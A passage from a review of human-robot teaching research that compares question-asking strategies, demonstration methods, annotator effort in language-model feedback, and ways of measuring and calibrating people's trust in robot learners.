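Asking questions helped Simon learn more accurate concepts from fewer examples. Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. But the questions did not significantly reduce teaching time, because people did not know when to stop and kept teaching after Simon had already learned the concept.

The comparison has a weakness. Everyone taught without questions first, so practice may have contributed to the better results in the other modes.

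People also disagreed about how much control they wanted. Between the third and fourth modes, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves, while the rest preferred to let Simon decide because this took less effort and seemed more balanced. Reactions to getting a question after every example were also mixed. One participant found it "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or sidelined. A steady stream of questions therefore spares some teachers the work of planning a lesson but burdens others.

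Cakmak and colleagues also made each question simpler, which meant Simon had to ask more questions. To limit the teacher's mental load, Simon could request a change to only one of the two shapes at a time. It sometimes needed two requests to get the example it wanted, and the first could be useless for learning. Participants often noticed these uninformative questions, which made up most of the ones they declined in the third mode.

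### Explaining what the robot is unsure of

Another way to make a question easier is to tell the teacher what it is for. In the mug-carrying study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the requirement it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, before it asked for more demonstrations. They compared this with a bare request for demonstrations and with a request that followed a display of the robot's current behaviour.

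Average NASA-TLX workload was 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 with the bare request and 28.3 after the display, and the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.480). Demonstration length did not differ significantly either. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five the display and two the bare request. One participant said that knowing exactly what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to correct it.

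The robot did learn significantly more after an explanation, but this depended on the researchers giving more weight to the requirement the robot had named, on the assumption that the teacher had concentrated on it. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation left the robot slightly worse than before. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Every participant gave three demonstrations per task in each condition, so the study could not show whether explanations would let teachers finish sooner.

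Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) then replaced the extra demonstrations with preference queries in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Twelve people compared simulated motions of a robot carrying a mug. The researchers separately varied the robot's starting assumptions and whether it told the person which requirement to focus on. With the improved assumptions, the robot discarded what earlier demonstrations seemed to show about a neglected requirement, so its queries concentrated on that requirement. Each person tried all four combinations and answered 20 queries in each.

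Both changes helped the robot learn, and they helped most when used together. The better starting assumptions had no effect on workload (*p* = 0.985), so more informative questions are not always more tiring. The explanations significantly reduced workload (*p* = 0.002) and made the questions easier to answer.

However, an explanation can make a question easier by narrowing it too much. In simulations with one neglected requirement, explained queries improved the robot's behaviour at first, but the benefit declined with more answers. Answers about the laptop alone contain no information about how to weigh it against everything else. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named requirement over the others, and another liked balancing them without guidance.

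Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of these explained queries with that of the explained demonstrations in their earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations, a large and significant difference. Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.205). With physical demand left out, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between motions on a screen spares people the work of moving a robot's arm, but these results do not show that it requires less thinking.

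Even the overall comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and did different amounts of teaching before rating it. One group answered 20 queries, and the other gave six demonstrations after a few practice ones.

### Questions during a task or after it

NASA-TLX can also miss a change in workload if one burden grows while another shrinks. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo et al., 2026) therefore adds questionnaire items for specific burdens of teaching. Its system runs on smart glasses and teaches a household robot about personal belongings, such as who owns a mug and where it goes.

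Eighteen people tidied everyday objects in a mock home under three arrangements. In one, they decided what to tell the robot. In the other two, the robot asked questions, either after the tidying or during it. In both cases it sought the same information and could ask at most three questions per object. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher means more of a burden.

| Measure | Person volunteers information | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
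|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Monitoring what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload was almost the same in all three arrangements (*p* = 0.546), but the specific burdens differed. People who had to volunteer information worried more about what information the robot still lacked. People who answered afterwards had to recall what they had done, and one participant returned to the table to look at an object before answering. Asking during the task seemed to interrupt people more, but the evidence is weak. The difference across all three arrangements was not significant (*p* = 0.096), and the direct comparison between asking during and after the task was only just significant (*p* = 0.046), with no correction for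 multiple comparisons.

The monitoring and interruption scores are each an average of three items. Such an average makes sense only if the items measure roughly the same thing, which researchers often check with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them, then for items with similar spread:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha was 0.84 for monitoring and 0.77 for interruption. With three items, 0.84 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.64, so people who rated one item high tended to rate the others high too.

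A third scale, for the burden of reconstructing the context, failed this check. Its alpha was only 0.28, and the average correlation between its items was 0.10. The items were about recalling how the person had handled an object, making sure that the robot meant the right object, and giving accurate information. Hardly anyone found it difficult to give accurate information, and 78 per cent of the ratings for that item were 1 or 2.

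Hu and colleagues therefore analysed the three items separately, and only the recall item differed significantly across the arrangements. Averaging all three would have shrunk the gap between asking afterwards and asking during the task from about 1.8 points to 0.8. But a single item is less reliable than a consistent scale, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

Eleven of the 18 participants most preferred being asked questions during the task, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information. One participant who liked the immediate questions accepted the occasional pause because answering right away saved the effort of remembering. The same person wanted to be able to stop the questions when busy, and most of Simon's teachers had also preferred that form of control.

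## What different forms of teaching cost the teacher

The form of teaching affects the teacher's work as much as the choice and timing of questions do. A person can demonstrate a task, rate an attempt, choose between two attempts, or point out which part of an attempt was good. Studies that measure several demands on the teacher rarely find one form that is best on all of them.

### Why a simple input can be hard to give

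Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, sort teaching into four types. Showing means giving a demonstration. Categorizing means labelling or rating a single example. Sorting means ranking several examples, and a preference query is its smallest case. Evaluating means correcting parts of an attempt or marking the good ones. Baraka and colleagues, however, use "evaluation" for a simple rating, which Koppol and colleagues count as categorizing.

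They compared the four types online with 144 people. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half on captions for pictures. Everyone answered five questions of each type, and the order of the types varied.

| Type | Spacecraft | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly it with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
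| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of one flight with a slider | Mark the parts of the picture that best justify a caption |

In both tasks, people rated evaluating as more mentally demanding than any other type of teaching. It also took the longest and was the most frustrating. In the spacecraft task, people found choosing between two flights harder than rating one, and choosing took longer than rating or flying.

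Koppol and colleagues found that demonstrations were among the easiest types of input to use, although they had expected inputs to become more demanding as the number of possible answers grew. Suppose a spacecraft flight has ten steps and the pilot chooses from four controls at each. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one of two possible answers, marking one continuous stretch of the flight is one of 55, and a demonstration is one of 4¹⁰, or more than a million. The researchers suggest that people take mental shortcuts and never consider most of the possibilities. A pilot only has to react to where the spacecraft is now.

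Marking the best part of a flight takes two movements of a slider, but the person first has to watch the flight, remember it, compare its parts and decide where the good part starts and stops. Half of the flights were failures, so people sometimes had to find the best part of a bad landing. The slider requires the teacher to pick out the relevant part of the flight, whereas a thumbs-down leaves the learner to work out which part was at fault.

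This result may not apply to physical corrections. Koppol and colleagues put these in the same type as marking good parts, but they tested only the marking. A teacher who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop reacts while the mistake is happening and may need to reflect much less.

Participants also had a secondary task, pressing a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, and their reaction times followed a different pattern from their ratings. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while evaluating, the type of teaching they had rated hardest. In the spacecraft task, the only significant difference was that people reacted more slowly while flying than while rating a flight. The researchers point out that people spent longer on evaluating and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle. People could also look away from a still picture without missing anything, but the spacecraft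 kept moving while they glanced at the circle. Reaction times may therefore partly reflect how easily people could look away.

People's preferences did not exactly match either measure. With the spacecraft, they liked flying best and ranked choosing between two flights above rating one, although choosing was slower and felt harder. With captions, they liked giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down best and ranked typing their own caption third. Evaluating came last in both tasks. The study did not train a learner on the answers, so it cannot show whether the more demanding inputs would have been worth the extra effort.

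### Guiding by hand, joystick or gesture

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of giving a robot demonstrations: guiding its arm by hand, steering it with a joystick, and steering it with hand gestures. In the gesture system, the robot follows the person's hand only while the hand is closed, so the person can open it and return to a comfortable position without moving the robot.

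Eight people taught three tasks on a test board: dropping a peg into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. They demonstrated each task in two or three layouts, giving 168 demonstrations in total. The robot normally replayed each demonstration at least three times in the same layout. About 4 per cent looked likely to damage the board or the robot, and the researchers counted these as failures.

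The last column of the table below shows the average length of a demonstration divided by the success rate. This is the demonstration time needed per successful replay if the robot replayed every demonstration once.

| Task | Method | Seconds per demonstration | Successful replays | Seconds per successful replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | By hand | 17.4 | 88.0% | 19.8 |
| Peg | Joystick | 26.1 | 99.2% | 26.3 |
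| Peg | Gestures | 38.2 | 92.7% | 41.2 |
| Probe | By hand | 19.5 | 83.0% | 23.5 |
| Probe | Joystick | 39.2 | 80.3% | 48.8 |
| Probe | Gestures | 41.6 | 72.2% | 57.6 |
| Cable | By hand | 24.0 | 58.1% | 41.3 |
| Cable | Joystick | 65.3 | 53.1% | 123.0 |
| Cable | Gestures | 74.8 | 48.8% | 153.3 |

With the peg, guiding by hand was almost nine seconds faster than the joystick, but 12 per cent of the replays failed, compared with less than 1 per cent for the joystick. Guiding by hand took less time per successful replay, but only because that measure leaves out the time the teacher spends dealing with failures. If each failed replay took the teacher another 51 seconds, for instance to notice it, find the peg and reset the board, the two methods would be level. If it took longer than that, the joystick would be better.

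Guiding by hand was the fastest and most successful method for the probe and the cable. It succeeded slightly more often than the joystick, by 2.7 and 5 percentage points, but the joystick took two to three times as long. Picking up a peg mostly requires moving straight down, which suits a joystick. The other tasks require turning the gripper while moving it, which joystick users had to do with separate commands.

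Vanc and colleagues report that mental demand, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 1.71 for guiding by hand, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. Guiding by hand was also the least frustrating, at 2.14, compared with 3.57 for the joystick and 3.00 for gestures. Physical demand was lowest with the joystick, at 1.57. These ratings cover all the tasks together, so they do not show whether the joystick was less mentally demanding in the peg task, where it worked best.

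All the respondents said guiding by hand was the easiest method. Five preferred it for future use, but two preferred gestures, which had the longest demonstrations in every task. The averages are consistent with seven completed questionnaires rather than eight, and the researchers treat the ratings as exploratory.

The study measured whether a robot could repeat a recorded demonstration, not whether it could learn from one. Demonstrations that each replay well may still be poor training data if they are inconsistent with one another, as the scripted demonstrations of Sun and colleagues were.

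### Trading mental effort for physical effort

In the *DexDirect* study, guiding a robot arm by hand led to a lower overall workload than controlling it from a distance, even though hand guiding takes strength. Ten people operated a robot arm with a many-jointed hand. With DexDirect, they pulled the arm around by a handle with one hand, while a webcam tracked the fingers of their other hand and the robot's fingers copied them. With the two competing systems, the robot's arm followed their movements from a distance. TeleDex tracked a smartphone, and AnyTeleop used a camera.

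Overall workload averaged 2.01 with DexDirect, 3.08 with TeleDex and 3.81 with AnyTeleop. DexDirect scored lower than TeleDex on mental demand (1.77 against 3.19) and frustration (1.47 against 2.79). It did worse only on physical demand (3.23 against 2.72).

The overall score is a plain average of six scales, so physical demand makes up a sixth of it. DexDirect and TeleDex would score the same only if physical demand made up almost three-quarters. Full NASA-TLX weighting never gives one scale more than a third, so DexDirect's advantage does not depend on the choice of weights. DexDirect's physical rating also covers more work, because people recorded 481 successful demonstrations with it and 151 with TeleDex in the same total time.

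However, each person had only 11 minutes with each system, two for each of four tasks and three for a fifth, plus a minute of practice per task. A test this short cannot detect physical tiredness that may build up over a working day. The robot's motors also carried the weight of the arm, and the researchers warn that a larger or heavier robot may be less comfortable to guide.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, found that people considered long-term use when choosing how to teach a robot. Twelve students, six of them experts in training robots, guided a robot arm by hand and steered it with a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse, a kind of joystick. Guiding by hand took less practice than the other methods and received the best ratings for mental demand, frustration and performance. It was the most physically demanding method but had the lowest total demand.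 Yet when asked which method they would use to collect data on a large scale, most of the students chose one of the other two.

These answers are compatible. A student who gave five demonstrations with each method was rating a few minutes of work, while the question about large-scale collection concerned hundreds of demonstrations, over which a small physical effort can add up. But the students were predicting how tired they would get, and nobody measured their fatigue after that many demonstrations.

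Guiding a robot by hand also takes time that the length of a demonstration doesn't include. The person's hands get in the way of the camera, and the recording contains the arm's positions but not the commands that would produce them. In this study, somebody therefore had to reset the scene after each demonstration so that the robot could repeat the movement alone. If the 17.4-second peg demonstrations in Vanc and colleagues' study had needed a second run at the same speed, each would have taken about 35 seconds, longer than the joystick's 26.

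The extra run can also spoil the data. One experienced demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks, and the researchers trained a separate robot model on each set. Guiding the robot by hand gave the most consistent movements and the best results for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse at pressing a bottle of hand sanitizer, because the recorded positions did not include how hard the person had pushed. The robot had to repeat these movements twice, with an adjustment that made them jerky.

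Li, Cui and Sadigh suggest combining a few demonstrations given by hand with a larger number given with the virtual-reality controller. For the glass, a model trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 for a model trained on 100 demonstrations given by hand. This is better evidence that teachers can do less physical work without an obvious loss in performance than that mixing demonstrations improves the robot.

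How easy a method seems also depends on what people compare it with. Guiding a robot's arm is easy compared with steering it from a distance, but not compared with doing the job oneself. In *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019) asked 24 people to stack blocks in four ways: with a gloved hand, with tongs fitted with sensors, by guiding a robot's arm, and by steering the arm from a distance. People found guiding the arm physically strenuous and steering it mentally demanding, and both led to a significantly higher workload than using a hand or tongs.

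The teaching method that is easiest for the person may produce movements a robot can't copy, such as turning a block over between the fingers. With the tongs, people had to grip and twist much as a robot would. Workload did not differ significantly between the hand and the tongs, so a well-designed tool can remove some of the conflict between what is easy for the teacher and what the robot can copy.

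### Teaching a whole task or one segment at a time

A long demonstration requires the teacher to keep the whole plan in mind, and one late mistake can ruin the demonstration. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) let teachers divide the task into segments. Sixteen people, 14 of them new to teaching robots by demonstration, guided a robot arm to take a carton from a box, set it on a table, grip it again from the side and put it on a shelf. They taught this once as a single movement and once in segments that they chose as they went. With segments, a teacher could have the robot carry out the part it had already learned and then continue teaching from there.

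Six people preferred teaching the whole task at once, eight preferred teaching it in segments, and two liked both. Teaching the whole task was significantly less physically demanding (*p* = 0.01), but teaching in segments involved significantly less time pressure (*p* = 0.03). Mental demand did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.42), although three people found it difficult to decide where to divide the task.

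Corrections probably explain the difference in time pressure. Teachers could correct a small part of the movement under either method, but people who taught the whole task struggled to tell when to start and stop a correction, and many kept correcting to the end of the movement. One feared having to "re-demonstrate everything to the robot if it fails". With segments, another could "save my work" by keeping what already worked.

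Success rates were 51.1 per cent for whole tasks and 65.5 per cent for segments. Ten people did better with segments, five with the whole task, and one equally well with both. A split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur by chance about three times in ten, and there was no significant difference in a score based on how many trials people needed (*p* = 0.98). Offering both methods would suit more teachers, but asking teachers which they like would not reliably identify the one that produces the better robot, because people's preferences did not reliably match the method that worked better for them.

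### Comparing, rating and editing a language model's answers

Annotators, the usual name for people who judge or correct the output of language models, do comparable work without any physical load. Researchers have measured how long this work takes far more often than how tiring it is. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of testing models rather than training them, but the annotators' job is much the same in both.

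For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. The lawyers scored each answer against a detailed checklist for some tasks and picked the better of two answers for others. Each score took a median of 4.73 minutes, and each comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes.

The researchers had instructed a model to write answers at three levels of quality. Lawyers favoured the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time when comparing answers, but only 54.2 per cent of the time when scoring them. Comparing looks both quicker and more accurate, but the higher-quality answers were usually longer. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which answer was longer and estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Length may be a sign of real quality in legal work, but a lawyer can also finish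 quickly by simply picking the longer answer.

Repetition also reduces the time per comparison. Each lawyer compared three answers in all three possible pairs, so they had already read both answers by the last pair. Three answers need three scores or three comparisons, but ten answers need ten scores or 45 comparisons if annotators judge every pair. At the median times, comparing every pair would be quicker than scoring for up to five answers and slightly slower for six. Researchers can avoid the extra comparisons by using only some of the pairs.

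Whether comparing saves time also depends on the material. For paintings, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports an average of 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 per rating. For image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant advantage with eight participants. A rating took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading. Comparing cannot save much time when most of the time is spent reading, and two long answers can take longer to read than one.

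Showing more options at once also saves time only up to a point. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators rated machine translations faster when they saw two side by side than one at a time, but adding a third or fourth did not save more time. When six annotators were asked how many they could handle together, their answers ranged from two to four.

Few studies of annotators measure both time and workload. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or by judging up to six sentences separately. Rating a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds, compared with 460 seconds for rating the sentences separately. At the end, the physicians filled in a workload questionnaire based on NASA-TLX.

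| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Whole answer | Separate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Physical demand | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Time pressure | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Success at the task | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Judging sentences took almost twice as long as judging whole answers and required more effort, but it was less frustrating, and the physicians felt more successful. An overall score would not show these differences, because the average workload, with the success scale reversed as it should be, is 3.33 for whole answers and 3.39 for sentences. With only six people, the differences on single scales are uncertain.

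Judging answers sentence by sentence took longer than rating them whole, and the extra time was worthwhile for only some purposes. The physicians agreed more about whether an answer was correct when they judged its sentences, but less about whether it was relevant, which is hard to tell from one sentence. Bologna and colleagues estimate that judging three sentences of an answer would take about as long as rating the whole answer and be as reliable.

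More detailed feedback does not always take much longer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked in two long answers, give reasons, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for choosing alone. In both cases, most of the work was reading a source document and both answers closely enough to form an opinion. Marking passages is similar to the evaluation that people found so hard in Koppol and colleagues' study, but it added little time here because the comparison was already demanding.

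A language model used the marked passages to rewrite the faulty parts, and each rewrite gave the researchers another pair of answers for training. A comparison alone yielded one pair, while the full procedure could yield about ten. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting these pairs, since some may be less useful than others. They also say that editing answers directly puts a high mental load on people, but they did not measure that load.

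Most of the evidence on editing is about how long it takes. *onPanda* (2026) describes a system in which annotators correct a model's output at the exact point where it goes wrong. The median annotation took 1.65 minutes for tasks with images, 1.93 minutes for audio and 31.31 minutes for agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions. Annotators made no corrections in more than half of the acceptable agentic responses, so they probably spent much of the half hour checking the model's work.

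Some figures for effort are calculated rather than measured by watching people. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) estimates that attaching a comment to particular lines of a program takes a reviewer about 5 seconds. The estimate adds up standard times for thinking, moving a hand to the mouse, pointing and pressing keys. It leaves out finding the fault, which may be the hardest part.

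Software can help teachers read and compare answers, but it can also slow them down. *DxHF* (2025) tested a tool that splits two answers into claims, highlights the important ones and links those that correspond. In a test with 160 online workers, people using the tool picked the answer that matched the reference judgment 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent without it, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average.

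Under the formula for information from preference queries, that improvement roughly doubles the information in each answer, from about 0.04 to 0.08 bits. The extra time would be worthwhile if an unaided comparison took longer than 18 seconds. This calculation is rough because it treats every comparison as equally difficult. Some workers said the highlights were a relief in complicated cases, and others said they were distracting in simple ones.

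Direct evidence on fatigue is even scarcer. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked the time and quality of annotators' work over long sessions with three formats: a plain choice between two answers, a five-point scale, and a new format that lets people record how unsure they are. The times per example were 45.2, 52.8 and 38.1 seconds respectively, and the study reports that quality declined least with the new format. But each format had a different group of only five people, so the differences may reflect the people rather than the formats. Shorter times also don't necessarily mean less fatigue, because tired annotators may speed up by reading less carefully.

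## Trust, and whether the teacher knows what the learner can do

After teaching a robot, the teacher has to decide what to let it do alone. This decision depends on trust, whereas effort and workload describe how demanding the teaching was. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* points out that people who trust a robot too much may push it beyond its capabilities, while those who trust it too little may leave it idle when it could help.

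### Trust, liking, satisfaction and use

*Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) defines trust as a person's attitude that a robot will help them achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty or vulnerability. A test of trust therefore has to put something at stake. In the planned study, a robot practises slicing a banana with a small plastic knife and dispensing vitamins. For the test of trust, it uses a large metal knife and medicines labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics.

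Under this definition, the owner of a mug-carrying robot can like it without trusting it, for example because it is amusing to watch. The owner can also be satisfied with this morning's coffee and still not want the robot to carry a full mug past a laptop tomorrow. Using the robot doesn't imply trust either, since an owner with a broken wrist may use it every day while expecting it to spill.

However, ratings of trust and liking tend to rise and fall together. In *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a study of a robot barista that people visited repeatedly, trust after the final visit correlated strongly with how likeable and useful people found the robot. People may come to like a robot because they trust it, or they may answer both questions from one general impression. Satisfaction with a visit depended partly on things such as whether the robot made the right coffee and how long it took.

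### Asking people how much they trust a robot

Jian, Bisantz and Drury's 2000 questionnaire has twelve statements about an automated system, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it, and seven express trust, such as that the system is reliable or dependable. Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the distrust statements and then average all twelve.

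Some of the wording fits a robot arm badly. For example, each person has to decide what it would mean for an arm to be deceptive. The positive statements also outnumber the negative ones, so someone who rates every statement 7 without reading closely gets an average of 4.5, above the neutral 4. The distrust statements come first, which may influence the answers to the rest.

Later questionnaires measure different kinds of trust separately. In Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, people rate a robot's performance (whether it is reliable and capable) and its morals (whether it is ethical and sincere), and they can mark a word as not applying. The owner of the mug robot might rate it as highly capable but decline to rate its sincerity, a difference that a single average would hide.

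People also differ in how readily they trust anything, so Moorman and colleagues planned to measure participants' general trust in automation before they watched the robot learn, and their trust in this particular robot at the end of the study. Without the first measurement, a teaching method could look more trustworthy just because more trusting people happened to try it.

A robot's manner can change people's ratings of it even when its abilities have not changed. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), people taught robots that had no learning algorithm, then rated how likely each robot was to master the skill. The average rating was 2.02 for a robot that showed no sign of engagement, 3.70 for one that appeared to pay attention, 4.40 for one that imitated the teacher's movements and 5.73 for one that did both.

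Real learning can inflate ratings too. *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* reports that people rated a learning robot's capabilities higher even when it had performed worse at the task. Questionnaire ratings of a robot's capability may therefore reflect its apparent eagerness or its improvement, as well as what it can do.

### Handing over, stepping in and ceasing to watch

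Researchers can measure trust without asking about it by observing whether people give a robot a task, when they stop supervising it and how often they step in. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people in a virtual maze that simulated an emergency evacuation chose whether to use a robot as a guide. An earlier report on the same line of work, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), found that trust fell significantly in the second round after a single failure in the first.

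People's reported trust can differ from their behaviour. *Faulty Robot HRI Study* describes an earlier experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, in which people who had worked with an error-free robot reported more trust than people whose robot had made mistakes, but the two groups' performance did not objectively differ. People became less cooperative when a task was potentially harmful or impossible to undo, so behaviour may reflect the stakes more than the robot's record.

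Moorman and colleagues use a stop button as their behavioural measure. Participants watch nine attempts by a robot that succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, and press the button if they feel unsafe or expect a failure. The researchers record whether people press the button and how long they wait before pressing it.

The number of presses is a poor measure of whether people press at the right moments. Suppose two of the nine attempts would fail if nobody intervened. One person stops both of them, plus one that would have succeeded. Another stops three that would have succeeded and lets the two failing attempts continue. Both people stepped in three times, so a simple count would give them the same level of trust. Researchers should therefore report interventions separately for attempts that were going to fail and attempts that were not. They can do this with scripted or recorded attempts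 because they know how each one ends.

Interventions are harder still to interpret during teaching. In human-gated training, the teacher supplies data by taking over, so a person may intervene often out of diligence rather than distrust.

Lack of supervision is similarly ambiguous. An owner who stops watching the robot may trust it, or may have to answer the door. Behavioural measures of trust work best when the person has a real alternative and loses something by choosing wrongly.

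### Calibrated trust

Trust is not like task success, where more is always better. A teacher who trusts a poor learner stops correcting it too soon and then lets it do things it cannot do. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches the learner's actual ability. One way to measure it is to ask the teacher to predict the robot's success rate, test the robot, and subtract:

calibration gap = predicted success rate − actual success rate

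A positive gap means that the teacher trusts the robot too much, and a negative one means too little.

Suppose two people each own a mug robot, and the robots were trained identically. A test of 20 trips in each of three situations gives the success rates below. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Situation | Actual success | First owner predicts | Gap | Second owner predicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
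| Empty table | 95% | 95% | 0 | 70% | −25 |
| Laptop on the table | 70% | 90% | +20 | 70% | 0 |
| Guests at the table | 45% | 85% | +40 | 70% | +25 |
| Average | 70% | 90% | +20 | 70% | 0 |

The second owner's average prediction is exactly right because the errors in the first and last rows cancel out, but this owner doesn't know where the robot is good and where it is bad. If we ignore the signs, the average gap is 20 points for the first owner and about 17 for the second, so they are almost equally far off in a typical situation.

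How much a gap matters depends on the decision. If carrying a mug takes the owner one minute and cleaning up a spill takes five, handing the job to the robot saves time only when it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. The first owner expects more than that in every situation, so hands over all three trips and spends an average of 4.5 minutes cleaning up spills. The second owner never expects as much as 80 per cent, so carries all three mugs and spends three minutes. The best choice would be to hand over only the trip across the empty table, which would take the owner an average of 2.25 minutes in total. The first owner would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, despite losing more time than the second.

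The first owner would also stop teaching at this point, because the robot seems good enough everywhere. The second would keep teaching it to cross an empty table, which it can already do. People make both mistakes in practice. In Sena and Howard's maze experiment, people without feedback tended to stop too soon. People who taught the robot Simon without hearing its questions often continued after it had learned the concept.

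Measuring the gap takes a fair number of trials. With 14 successes in 20 trips, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, so a prediction of 80 per cent could still be right. The teacher also has to predict the same thing that the researchers test. If asked only about "carrying mugs", the owner may or may not take the laptop and the guests into account.

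People seem to want the information such predictions require. In an online study reported in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), 13 participants asked for the robot's real success rate or examples of failure on the task, and eight wanted to watch it make repeated attempts. Another 31 wanted to know more about the task or thought about how hard it would be for the robot.

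### What a failure does to a teacher's trust

A robot's failure can also affect how its teachers see themselves. In *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers*, Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021) had people teach a robot several tasks, but programmed it in advance to succeed or fail. When it failed, people trusted both the robot and themselves less, although their teaching had not affected the result.

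Teachers therefore need well-calibrated trust in themselves as well as in the robot. Those who wrongly blame their own demonstrations may keep recording new ones for a robot that cannot learn the task, while those who wrongly blame the robot may give up when a few better demonstrations would have been enough. A questionnaire that covers only trust in the robot would miss both errors.

Human teachers are often patient with a pupil who makes a mistake after weeks of progress. In *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots’ Errors on Human Teachers’ Trust*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) expected people to show robots the same patience. First, 173 people rated how serious various errors would be in preparing food. Other participants then remotely taught robots their own food preparation preferences. The robots improved over several rounds of practice, and at the end made either no error,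 a small one or a big one.

*Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* (Aliasghari, 2021), a thesis that covers the same experiment with 139 participants, reports that teachers did not show this patience. Their opinions improved as the robots did, but even a small error at the end significantly damaged trust, and a big error damaged it more. Trust was also related to teachers' personalities and to how readily they trusted other people.

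The teachers' loss of trust may have been reasonable, because a mistake is evidence about a robot and a careful owner should expect somewhat less of it afterward. To find out whether trust fell too far, the researchers would have needed to compare people's predictions with the robots' success rates over further attempts.

A simple model gives an idea of how far trust might reasonably fall. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) represents trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Average trust is α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure a fixed amount to β, though these amounts vary from person to person.

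Suppose a person starts with both totals at 2, so trust is 0.5, and a success adds 1 while a failure adds 2. An immediate failure lowers trust to 2/6, or 0.33. If the failure comes after 18 successes, trust falls only from 20/22 to 20/24, or from 0.91 to 0.83. In this model, a long good record reduces the loss of trust but does not prevent it. The model has no term for the size of an error, so it would treat a dropped lettuce leaf and a dropped knife alike. It also has no term for a robot's progress, which Aliasghari and colleagues thought might make teachers forgiving.

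### Teaching a robot compared with watching it learn

In ordinary teaching, the robot's performance is hard to separate from the teacher's involvement, because a more involved teacher may also produce a better robot. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, separated the two by controlling how a virtual robot behaved. They randomly assigned people either to teach the robot or to supervise it while it learned to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from frequent mistakes to almost none.

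The teachers kept more of their trust in the robot through its early mistakes than the supervisors did, and by the end they trusted it more to perform additional tasks. They also took more credit for its improvement. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

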